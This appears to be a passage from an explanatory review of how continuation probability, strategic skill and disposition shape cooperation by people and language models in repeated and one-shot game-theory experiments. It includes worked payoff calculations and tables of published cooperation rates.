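People cooperate more when another round is more likely. In a 2005 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, they cooperated in 9% of decisions when δ was 0, 27% when it was 0.5 and 38% when it was 0.75. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) summarizes later experiments, which found that cooperation is higher when it is risk-dominant and increases with experience. The stricter threshold therefore has some predictive value, although it comes from an arbitrary assumption about what players expect.

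Responding this way requires no concern for others. Kasberger and colleagues compared people with simple programs that learn by trial and error which moves earn them most. According to Anwar and Georgalos, cooperation depended on the same economic factors in both groups, though the programs cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky.

Reshuffling partners after every round has a similar effect to lowering δ, because a player who defects will probably not meet the victim again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% with changing ones. No model's cooperation rate fell nearly as much. Gemma's fell the most, from 93% to 88%, while Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%. Phi's result is especially hard to explain by concern for others,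 because such concern would give Phi no reason to treat strangers better than a regular partner.

### Intelligence and cooperation in people

If responding to δ takes skill, more intelligent people might cooperate more when cooperation is an equilibrium. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019, 2022) found that cognitive ability influences cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no fixed end. According to *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026), the main reason is that more able players make fewer errors in carrying out their strategies.

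Small errors can greatly reduce cooperation in a repeated game. Suppose two players follow grim trigger, but each defects by accident in 5% of rounds. The chance that neither has slipped after ten rounds is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If they slip in only 1% of rounds, it is 82%. The pair that makes fewer errors cooperates far more, although all four players chose the same strategy and may care equally little about each other. In the one-shot game, errors at the same rates would raise a selfish player's cooperation rate, because that player intends to defect.

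Gill and Rosokha removed this source of error by having students choose complete strategies, which a computer then carried out. In their experiment, 394 students at Purdue University played 25 repeated games with changing partners. At the start of each game, each student chose one of ten strategies, such as grim trigger or always defecting. Cognitive ability, measured with an 11-question test of abstract pattern reasoning, did not predict cooperation in these data.

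Scores on the reasoning test did predict how players reasoned about each other. Gill and Rosokha sorted students by their strategies and their stated beliefs about others' choices. A *level-1* player expects others to pick strategies at random and responds to that. A *level-2* player expects others to be level-1 players and responds to them. Among students whom the method could place in exactly one of the two groups, a test score one standard deviation higher went with a 9-percentage-point higher chance of being level-2. That chance rose by 22 percentage points between the first game and the last.

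Level-2 reasoning sometimes raised cooperation and sometimes lowered it. The continuation probability was always 0.75, with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, but the reward for mutual cooperation differed between students. The table shows the thresholds these payoffs imply and the share of players who, in their first game, chose a strategy that begins with defection. It uses a wider version of the classification, which also assigns each student who fitted both levels to one of them.

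| Reward R | Cooperation threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Level-1 players who open with defection | Level-2 players who open with defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 76% | 99% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 32% | 53% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 2% | 0% |

With a reward of 32, cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. Level-2 players expected others to be unfriendly, and nearly all of them defected. With a reward of 48, they expected others to cooperate, and none opened with defection. Among players who fitted neither level, the share who opened with defection instead rose from about a third at a reward of 32 to almost three-quarters at 48.

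Part of this contrast comes from the method, which classifies players as level-1 or level-2 only if their strategy does reasonably well given their beliefs, so these players were bound to respond sensibly to the reward. But the method doesn't guarantee the link with the reasoning test, and that link suggests a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. Ability can raise cooperation by preventing slips. Once a computer prevents slips for everyone, ability affects cooperation through predictions about other players, which favor cooperation under some payoffs and defection under others. Averaging over the three rewards could then hide both effects.

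### Language models and the chance of another round

Cooperation between early language models did not seem to depend on δ. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates whatever the continuation probability or the reward for cooperation, and another in which GPT-4 did not respond to changes in δ. More recently, *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, found that δ made little difference in repeated play.

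Varying δ can show whether agents respond to incentives only if the tested values lie on both sides of the threshold for cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperation is both an equilibrium and risk-dominant at every δ from 0.7 to 0.9, so a skilled selfish agent could cooperate throughout that range and look insensitive to incentives. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) used a repeated trust game with six values of δ from 0.70 to 0.95, all of which would be above both thresholds under either of the common payoff tables. Cooperation was near its highest at 0.925 for most models, and further increases helped some models and hurt others. This result shows how models handle long games, but not necessarily whether they cooperate for strategic reasons.

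*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) does test values of δ on both sides of the cooperation threshold. The study gave six models the instructions and conditions of Dal Bó's experiment, with payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10. These payoffs put the cooperation threshold at 0.54 and the risk-dominance threshold at 0.67, so δ = 0.5 is slightly too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium and δ = 0.75 is above both thresholds. The table shows cooperation rates, including those from a separate condition in which players knew the game had exactly one round.

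| | Exactly one round | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 | 38% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

People's cooperation rose by 10 points between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75. No model's cooperation rose by more than one point, and cooperation by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 fell by about ten. Claude 3.5 almost always cooperated under all three values of δ, and the two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, almost always defected. The results for these three values alone would suggest that Claude 3.5 is unusually generous and that the two reasoning models are selfish.

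The first two columns give reason to doubt Claude's generosity. A game that continues with probability 0 has only one round, so the two conditions offer identical incentives. People treated them alike, but Claude 3.5 cooperated 38% of the time in one and always in the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that phrases about the future may trigger cooperation in models even when there are no later rounds. The one-round rates are all multiples of 1/32, so they probably rest on only a few dozen decisions per model, but a gap of more than 60 points is too large to blame on chance.

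The same problem affects comparisons between random and fixed endings. In games expected to last two rounds, people cooperated 17 points more when the ending was random than when they knew the length in advance, and so did the models on average. In single-round games, where a random ending cannot matter, the difference was about −1 point for people but still 17 points for the models. The wording alone could therefore account for the models' apparent response to incentives in the longer games. The two Claude models produced nearly all of the models' single-round difference.

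The reasoning models' constant defection is also hard to interpret. A selfish player who expected the other player to defect would do the same, and this would not be a strategic mistake, since always defecting is an equilibrium at δ = 0.75 too. But a model that recognized the prisoner's dilemma and repeated the one-shot answer would also defect every time.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) found a much larger response to δ in one model. In its 24-player tournaments, language models played against ten standard strategies and each other. After each phase, the more successful players multiplied and the less successful ones disappeared. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60, and the prompt included the chance that the match would end. The table gives the results for the newer models.

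| Continuation probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 96% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 85% | 88% |

Gemini's difference of 75 points across the threshold is close to that of the invented selfish planner. GPT-4o mini cooperated slightly less above the threshold than below it. The prompt told both models to maximize their total score, so GPT-4o mini, which nearly always cooperated at δ = 0.25, either didn't follow that instruction or didn't work out what it implied. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the model as hopeful or trusting, and acknowledge that "naïve" would also fit.

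Some of the change may come from match length rather than from a change in either model's strategy. Short matches consist mostly of first moves, so a player that opens by cooperating and later retaliates will look more cooperative in them. For example, *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, so it cooperates exactly once per match against a player that always defects. A match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so tit-for-tat's cooperation rate is 1 − δ, which is 10% at δ = 0.90 and 75% at δ = 0.25. Comparing only first moves would avoid this problem.

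The models also met different partners in each tournament. At δ = 0.25, copies of Gemini came to make up most of the population and GPT-4o mini was eliminated after two phases, so GPT-4o mini's 96% reflects only early, friendlier opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once. None of this is likely to explain Gemini's fall to 2%, because short matches should have raised its cooperation rate if it opened by cooperating.

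Models did mention δ when explaining their moves, though not always correctly. In a match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, a Gemini model cited this chance as a reason to prioritize short-term points and defect. With these payoffs, cooperation remains an equilibrium until the chance of ending exceeds 50%. The model's other argument, that its partner had defected twice in three moves, was better. But the partner was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which would have returned to cooperation if Gemini had cooperated.

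Testing a model at a single value of δ can't show why it cooperates, even if that value is realistic. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 played repeated games with people at δ = 0.80 and payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0. It opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games and almost never defected first when the players could not chat. This δ is above both thresholds for these payoffs (0.35 and 0.65), so a selfish agent that expected reciprocity would have done the same. The people faced the same incentives but cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and 84% when they could exchange messages before the first round. Chat changed neither the payoffs nor δ, so the increase shows how much expectations and promises can affect cooperation when δ is above the thresholds.

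### A known last round

If both players know which round is the last, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, however long the game is. Each player does better by defecting in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. This argument, called *backward induction*, assumes that each player expects the other to follow it. A skilled and selfish agent that expects something else should act differently. For example, in a ten-round game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 against a partner that plays grim trigger, defecting from the start earns 3 + 9 = 12 points. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 18 + 3 = 21, and cooperating throughout earns 20. The selfish agent's best plan differs from unconditional cooperation only in the last round, so the two agents' cooperation rates would be 90% and 100% averaged over the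 ten rounds, but 0% and 100% in the last round alone.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how models react to a known ending. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, with outcomes ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. The game ended at the first attack or after ten periods. In one condition the models knew about the ten-period limit, and in the other the prompt said the number of periods was unknown. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games per condition.

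An attack ended 65% of games with an unknown ending and all games with a known one. Sonnet's games went from no attacks to an attack in every game. These figures overstate how often individual agents attacked, because a single attacker ends the game, but the share of agents that attacked still rose from 49% to 83%. Three-quarters of the games with a known ending finished in the first period, so the models were not simply waiting for the last period to attack.

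The models mentioned backward induction, the textbook argument, in 27% of their written reasoning entries when the ending was known and in 1% when it was not. Gemini reasoned from period 10 back to period 1 and concluded that attacking immediately was the only strategy consistent with backward induction.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the ranking of outcomes that Chupilkin gave the models, because an attack in this game also stops all later payoffs. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 5, 4, 2 and 0 points per period. In period 9, attacking a peaceful partner earns 5 points. Holding back earns 4, plus 2 when both attack in period 10, for 6 in total. Peace until the last period is then an equilibrium, and so is immediate attack. The prompt gave no numbers, so the models could have assumed payoffs for which the textbook argument works. Or they may have recognized that the game had a known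 last period and recalled the argument that usually goes with it, as Teo suspected of Qwen in the public goods game. Sonnet's jump from 0% to 100% proves that it noticed the ending, but is weaker evidence that it worked out what the ending implied.

Model size seems to affect whether agents respond at all when cooperation is an equilibrium. Teo found that the largest Qwen model changed its behavior when the game was open-ended, but the smaller ones did not. Even the largest rarely reacted to a marked final round, whereas the 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, many of them far stronger, largely defected in the last round.

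Backward induction is a fair standard only for agents that know when the game ends. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their earlier paper on this point. Seven models had played 15-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and could make promises to each other. The first version of the paper judged their cooperation against constant defection, the prediction for a game whose last possible round every player knows. When the researchers checked the prompts, they found that these gave the current round number but not when the game would end.

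The models had cooperated in 89% to 95% of their valid responses, and they kept cooperating through round 15. Under the original reading, this was a large and persistent departure from rational play, which could have been taken for poor reasoning or goodwill. Under the corrected reading, it may be neither, because an agent that believes another round is likely enough can cooperate for selfish reasons. The prompts gave no δ, so each model had to make its own estimate. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now report the cooperation without comparing it to any equilibrium.

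They also found that some of the recorded defections were empty answers rather than choices to defect. Models that reasoned at length had reached the response length limit before answering, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 decisions by one model, Kimi K2. Its empty answers accounted for most of the apparent decline in cooperation, to 76%, in later rounds of the original data. That decline resembled what would happen if models had begun to anticipate the end of the game.

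## Why does skill raise cooperation in some sets of games and lower it in others?

Skill tends to lower a selfish agent's cooperation rate in one-shot dilemmas. It tends to raise that rate in repeated games if future rounds matter enough to make cooperation worthwhile and the agent expects its partner to reciprocate. The average cooperation score over a set of games can therefore rise or fall with skill, depending on which games are in the set. Two research teams could test the same models on different games and reach opposite conclusions about whether more capable models are more cooperative.

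### Correlations between two games

With strategic skill in place of general capability, the earlier two-cause model of a game's score becomes

score = *a* × disposition + *b* × skill + noise.

The loading *a* is positive in every game, while *b* is negative in one-shot dilemmas and positive in repeated games above the threshold. Suppose for now that disposition, skill and noise are unrelated to one another. The correlation between two scores in standard units is the average of their product. Multiplying out gives *a*₁*a*₂ × disposition², *b*₁*b*₂ × skill² and mixed terms such as *a*₁*b*₂ × disposition × skill. The two squares average 1 and the mixed terms average 0, which leaves

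correlation = *a*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂.

As an invented example, let *a* be 0.3 in every game, and let *b* be −0.6 in one-shot games and +0.6 in repeated ones.

| Pair of games | Part due to disposition | Part due to skill | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two one-shot games | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Two repeated games | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| One of each | 0.09 | −0.36 | −0.27 |

Cooperation in two one-shot games correlates at 0.45 across agents, and skill accounts for four-fifths of that correlation because less skilled agents cooperate more in both games. Both games load negatively on skill, but the product of two negative loadings is positive, so the correlation alone doesn't show that skill lowers cooperation. The same correlation arises between two repeated games, where more skilled agents cooperate more.

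If agents that cooperate in one-shot games also cooperate more in repeated ones, that is better evidence of a general disposition than a correlation within either type, because disposition raises the correlation between the two types while skill lowers it. But a study would need about 105 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as −0.27, and models from the same developer are hardly independent.

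If disposition and skill are correlated at *ρ*, the formula gains the term *ρ*(*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁). With *ρ* = 0.5, two one-shot games correlate at 0.27 and two repeated games at 0.63. The mixed pair stays at −0.27 because *a*₁*b*₂ and *a*₂*b*₁ cancel out.

### Scores built from ten games

Suppose a researcher adds up the scores from eight one-shot games and two repeated ones, and disposition and skill are again unrelated. Each unit of disposition raises the total by 10 × 0.3 = 3, and each unit of skill changes it by 2 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.6 = −3.6. Each game has a noise variance of 1 − 0.3² − 0.6² = 0.55, or 5.5 for all ten. The total has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3.6² + 5.5) = 5.24, so it correlates at −3.6/5.24 = −0.69 with skill and 3/5.24 = 0.57 with disposition.

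The last column of the table gives Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely the parts of a test agree. Researchers often look for a value of at least 0.7.

| One-shot games | Repeated games | Correlation with skill | Correlation with disposition | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.84 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.69 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
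| 0 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

The balanced set tracks disposition best, even though every game in it depends more on skill than on disposition. It also has the worst alpha, because different agents look cooperative in its one-shot games than in its repeated games. A researcher who dropped games to improve alpha would end up with games of one type and a score that mostly measures skill or the lack of it.

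Adding more games of the same type averages out noise but not the effect of skill, which is the same each time. Even with an unlimited number of one-shot games, the score would correlate at −0.89 with skill and only 0.45 with disposition.

A set of only one-shot games can produce a convincing "cooperation factor" that mostly reflects lack of skill. In the example, the strongest factor in ten one-shot games explains about half of the variation in scores, and every game loads on it in the same direction. In the balanced set, the strongest factor is skill, which explains about 42% of the variation, with positive loadings for repeated games and negative ones for one-shot games. Disposition explains about 15%. For a balanced set, the plain average is therefore a better measure of disposition than the strongest factor.

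Equal numbers of one-shot and repeated games cancel out skill's effect on cooperation only if that effect is equally strong in both types. If the effect, *b*, is −0.6 in one-shot games and +0.3 in repeated ones, five of each gives a score that correlates at −0.35 with skill. Finding the right mix requires a measure of skill from outside the games, and a researcher who has one can also adjust for skill statistically.

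The loading *b* also depends on which agents are in the sample. If most of them care strongly about their partners, *b* could be positive even in one-shot games, because the more skilled agents would make fewer errors and so cooperate more. In repeated games, *b* could be negative if the more skilled agents correctly expect their partners to defect.

### One-shot and repeated play in *CoopEval*

*CoopEval* compared one-shot and repeated versions of the same games, which partly tests this account. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played in every combination three times and made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts used neutral labels for the options and left out the names of the games.

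Three of the four dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the three-player public goods game, and a simultaneous trust game in which one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. The fourth was the *traveler's dilemma*, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims match, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, both get the lower claim, plus 2 points for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. When both claim 5, a player who drops to 4 earns 6, and similar undercutting leads selfish players down to 2.

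*CoopEval* ran each game once on its own, then with several additions meant to make cooperation rewarding. One repeated the game with a continuation probability of 0.8, well above what cooperation requires in these games. Another gave agents new partners each round and showed them records of those partners' past play. Others let agents delegate their choice to a mediator or sign contracts that moved points between players. Tewolde, who led the *CoopEval* research, points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that none of these additions requires an agent to value the others' welfare.

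In the unmodified games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Repeating the games raised the average score over the four dilemmas from 0.07 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation.

We can calculate some average cooperation rates from average payoffs and the payoff rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, each act of cooperation takes 1 point from the player who cooperates and gives the other player 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the cooperation rate. In the public goods game, it is 1 plus half the contribution rate. In the trust game, the average payoff depends only on how often the first player invested, because the second player's choice changes only how the total is divided. In the traveler's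 dilemma, it equals the average of the lower claim in each pair. The table applies these rules to the published payoffs. The figures for repeated play give more weight to earlier rounds.

| Game | Measure | One-shot | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation rate | 10% | 77% |
| Public goods game | Contribution rate | 3% | 33% |
| Trust game | How often the first player invests | 9% | 89% |
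| Traveler's dilemma | Lower claim, from 2 to 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

On average, these models cooperate much more when cooperation can serve their own interests. To check whether the models that cooperate most in one-shot games cooperate least in repeated ones, as the loadings in the example imply, a researcher needs each model's cooperation rate, not just the averages.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, payoffs give a rough estimate of these rates. A player's average payoff is 1, minus its own cooperation rate, plus twice its partners' rate. The agents don't know whom they are facing, so every model's partners should cooperate at roughly the same rate. GPT-4o's payoff of 0.72 then implies a cooperation rate of about 47%, which fits the reported rate of about half.

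The calculation fails in repeated games because partners respond to what a model does. A payoff of 1.75 could come from a model that cooperates 75% of the time with partners that do the same, from one that always cooperates with partners that cooperate 87.5% of the time, or from one that cooperates 45% of the time with partners that cooperate 60% of the time.

GPT-4o had the lowest average payoff in repeated games, at 0.50 on the common scale, compared with 0.54 to 0.65 for the other models. It came last in every game except the prisoner's dilemma, where Qwen3-30B did slightly worse. This is consistent with a model that cooperates by mistake in one-shot games and fails to sustain cooperation in repeated ones, but excessive generosity toward partners that exploit it could also explain the low payoffs. The margins of error also overlap heavily.

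The models' opening moves are more direct evidence. GPT-4o often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods game and traveler's dilemma, which is less cooperative than a skilled player should be. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B did the same, yet in one-shot play they defected almost every time, as a skilled player would. A single dimension of skill doesn't easily explain this combination, unless recognizing a dominant option is much easier than planning for a repeated game.

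GPT-4o's written reasoning also suggests that some of its one-shot cooperation was a mistake. It sometimes recognized that one option was dominant but still randomized to "stay unpredictable". In one-shot play, only the reasoning version of Gemini appealed to trust or the welfare of the group, and only in a few responses. Under the additions that made cooperation advantageous, models most often justified their choices by their own payoff and by what other rational players would do. GPT-5.2 categorized these explanations, some of which may be rationalizations.

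A simulation of competition between the models supports the same distinction. Models with higher payoffs gradually became a larger share of the population. Tewolde reports that with nothing added to the games, the simulation eliminated GPT-4o and the average payoff on the common scale fell to 0.02. With repetition, the average rose to 0.99. Cooperating lowered a model's payoff in one-shot games and raised it in repeated ones.

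### When every score is near zero

Two sets of scores can be correlated only if both vary. In the one-shot games of *CoopEval*, five of the six models had cooperation rates at or near zero, a *floor effect*. Suppose those five had cooperated exactly 0% of the time in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, while GPT-4o cooperated 50% and 20% of the time. The correlation between the games would be 1.0. Without GPT-4o, it would be undefined because the remaining scores would not vary.

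A perfect correlation in this case would not show whether cooperation is a general trait, because it would depend entirely on one model. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and the usual test isn't reliable when one extreme score determines the result. *CoopEval* therefore provides good evidence that repetition changes average behavior, but its data are too weak to tell us much about the loadings.

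The floor could also disappear or deepen as models change. Once every model can identify defection as the dominant strategy, further differences in skill no longer affect one-shot scores, and *b* approaches zero. Any remaining cooperation would be better evidence of disposition than GPT-4o's, provided the prompt allows generosity.

The prompts in *CoopEval* told each model to maximize its own total points, so a model that sacrificed points for its partner would have disobeyed. This suited the experiments, which were designed to find arrangements that work even for selfish agents. But it means that near-universal defection doesn't show that the models lack concern for others. Under such an instruction, *a* may be close to zero because models follow the instruction whether or not they care about their partners.

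An instruction to be selfish doesn't affect every model in the same way. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested selfish and cooperative personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona than under the cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini instead cooperated more under the cooperative persona. A selfish player can have good reason to cooperate in a repeated game, but multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change that reason. An instruction about goals may therefore add differences between models that come from neither disposition nor strategic skill.

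### Which way published test sets lean

The effect of skill on cooperation depends on the rules agents play under as well as on which games they play. *The Memory Curse* used the same four kinds of dilemma as *CoopEval*, but told agents after each round that another was very likely, typically with 99% probability. Skill should mostly raise cooperation in those repeated games and lower it in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games. *The Memory Curse* also had copies of the same model play each other, so one copy's mistake could provoke retaliation from another and reduce the model's score further.

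An average over all of *CoopEval* would also favor skilled models, because a cooperative outcome can be an equilibrium in 20 of its 24 combinations of dilemma and condition. The other four are plain one-shot games. This mix suits one of the benchmark's stated aims, to measure reasoning about cooperation.

Skilled models don't always find a cooperative equilibrium when one exists, though. When partners changed every round, the average payoffs imply cooperation rates of only 41% in the prisoner's dilemma with simple records of past play and 36% with more detailed ones. The two Gemini models, which performed best overall, had the lowest payoffs in both versions, and GPT-4o had the highest. Models in these conditions also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. *b* may therefore not be positive for such games.

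The effect of skill also depends on which rounds of a repeated game researchers score. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested four models in four games with various forms of messaging, and focused on decisions in the final round of repeated play. If models know which round is the last, skill should lower cooperation there, as in a one-shot dilemma. In the study, repetition didn't systematically increase final-round cooperation. GPT-4o agents with cooperative personalities kept cooperating fully, but other pairings generally cooperated less than in one-shot play.

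In the ten-round prisoner's dilemmas of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, skill can both raise and lower cooperation within a single game. Models knew the number of rounds, and some of their opponents were fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, a selfish agent should defect only in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern when averaged over the cooperation games, cooperating 87% of the time in the first round, more than 54% through the ninth and never in the tenth. Skill therefore raises average cooperation over the ten rounds against opponents that reciprocate, despite lowering it in the last round, but lowers it throughout against opponents that always defect.

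In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open models play a more varied set of six games in two groups of five, usually for five rounds. The table classifies the games by what a skilled, selfish agent would do in a single round.

| Game | Best choice for a selfish agent | Likely effect of skill on cooperation |
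|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Take as much as possible | Lowers it |
| Shared resource with punishment | Depends on whether others will punish | Unclear |
| Public goods | Keep everything | Lowers it |
| Weakest link | Match the lowest effort it expects from others | Raises it if others are likely to try hard |
| Collective risk | Contribute if its share is needed to reach the target | Raises it, up to the amount needed |
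| Team production | Take just enough from the pool to do its part | Depends on how researchers score it |

In the shared-resource game, an agent gains 1 for each token it takes from the common pool and loses only 0.3 from its share of the pool, so it earns the most by taking the maximum, whatever the others do. In the weakest-link game, an agent's payoff is twice the lowest effort of any player minus its own effort. Choosing 10 is best if everyone else chooses 10, but choosing 0 is best if anyone else chooses 0. Skill helps an agent work out both of these responses, and which one it chooses depends on what it expects the other nine players to do.

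In team production, a score can easily misrepresent cooperation. Each player takes up to 10 tokens from a shared pool to improve the quality of its own work. The members' qualities multiply together, and everyone earns a reward only if both groups produce at least 50 units. If all ten players take 6 tokens, each group produces about 54 units and everyone gains, but if they all take 5, output falls to 23 and everyone loses. A model that takes little might look considerate, but its restraint makes the project fail, while one that takes 10 wastes tokens but still lets the group succeed. Taking 6 is also an equilibrium, because a single player who drops to 5 reduces its group's output to 46, below the required 50.

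The set is therefore closer to balanced than a set of four one-shot dilemmas, but cooperation can vary more in some of its games than in others. Play was close to the group's optimum 64% of the time in the weakest-link game, 2.4% in the public goods game and 0.5% in the plain shared-resource game. Few models cooperated fully in the last two, which are the games where skill should lower cooperation.

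Kumar and colleagues also found that larger models played closer to the group's optimum on average. On a scale from 0 (the group's optimum) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), models ten times larger were about 0.05 to 0.06 closer to the optimum. Their regression allowed average behavior to differ between games but estimated a single effect of size for all six. If size raised cooperation in the weakest-link game and lowered it in the public goods game, that estimate would average the two effects and could conceal both.

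## Do models of similar strategic skill still differ in cooperation?

A researcher can keep skill from distorting a comparison by choosing agents that have about the same amount of it. In the two-cause model, two equally skilled agents have the same skill term, so subtracting one score from the other leaves

difference in scores = *a* × difference in disposition + difference in noise.

This works whether skill raises or lowers cooperation in the game, so the researcher doesn't need to know which it does.

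Matching agents on skill is only as good as the measure of skill. If a test correlates at 0.7 with the skill that the games demand, agents with identical test scores still have about half of the original variance in that skill (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). A test that every agent passes can't show how their skill differs. The agents also need similar opponents, because most models cooperate more with partners that cooperate.

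### Twenty-five models in 38 games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University compared 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games, ten of which he classed as cooperation games, and made 826,990 decisions over 51,906 trials. All the games had a stated length, usually ten rounds.

Affonso found that models performed similarly in games that test strategic skill, although he hadn't selected them for equal skill. He measured the spread in their scores with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination, where players gain by making matching choices, and 0.11 for strategic depth, where games reward thinking several steps ahead. Cooperation varied more, ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the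 25 published averages give a coefficient of 0.52.

The table shows how cooperation changed within the three largest developers' product lines, leaving out versions with extended reasoning.

| Product line | Cooperation rate, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50%, GPT-4.1 39%, GPT-5 6% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15%, GPT-5 2% |
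| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56%, Gemini 3.1 36% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8%, Gemini 2.5 29%, Gemini 3 57% |
| Anthropic Opus | 4.5 70%, 4.6 72% |
| Anthropic Sonnet | 4.5 69%, 4.6 71% |
| Anthropic Haiku | 4.5 40% |

Affonso emphasizes that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's generations while rising from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. The OpenAI figures compare a Mini model with a smaller Nano model, but cooperation fell nearly as much within the Mini line alone. If newer models are more skilled, skill can't explain both trends unless it raises cooperation in some models and lowers it in others. The trends don't hold for the larger models, however. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as much as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

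GPT-5 Nano's score is also hard to attribute to greater skill. It cooperated only 2% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, whereas a skilled selfish model that recognized an opponent like tit-for-tat would cooperate until the last round.

### How well matched were the models?

The models at the two ends of Affonso's range played different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku, played one another and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

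Differences in how often opponents cooperated affect the gap of about 30 points between Anthropic's small and large models. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5% of the time after its opponent defected. Haiku 4.5 did so 69% and 5% of the time. But Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in only 50%. If Haiku kept its response rates but met opponents as cooperative as Opus's, it would cooperate about 51% of the time after the first round, compared with 68% for Opus, and the gap would shrink from 32 points to 17. This calculation probably corrects too much, because some opponents copy a model's moves, so a model that cooperates more also gets more cooperation from them.

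Models that faced the same kinds of opponents still differed widely in cooperation. Among the nine larger models, cooperation ranged from 23% for GPT-5.3 to 71.5% for Opus 4.6. Among the other 16, it ranged from 1.5% to 57%.

Whether the models were equally skilled is less certain. The coefficient of variation depends partly on how researchers express a score. If Affonso's cooperation rates are converted to defection rates, their coefficient falls from 0.52 to 0.34. If models coordinated 90% of the time on average, a coefficient of 0.06 would mean a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the same results expressed as failures to coordinate would have a coefficient of 0.54. The standard deviation for cooperation, about 20 points, would still be much larger. But the coordination scores could be similar because the games were easy. The fixed opponents always chose the same option or alternated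 between two, so a model only had to notice the pattern.

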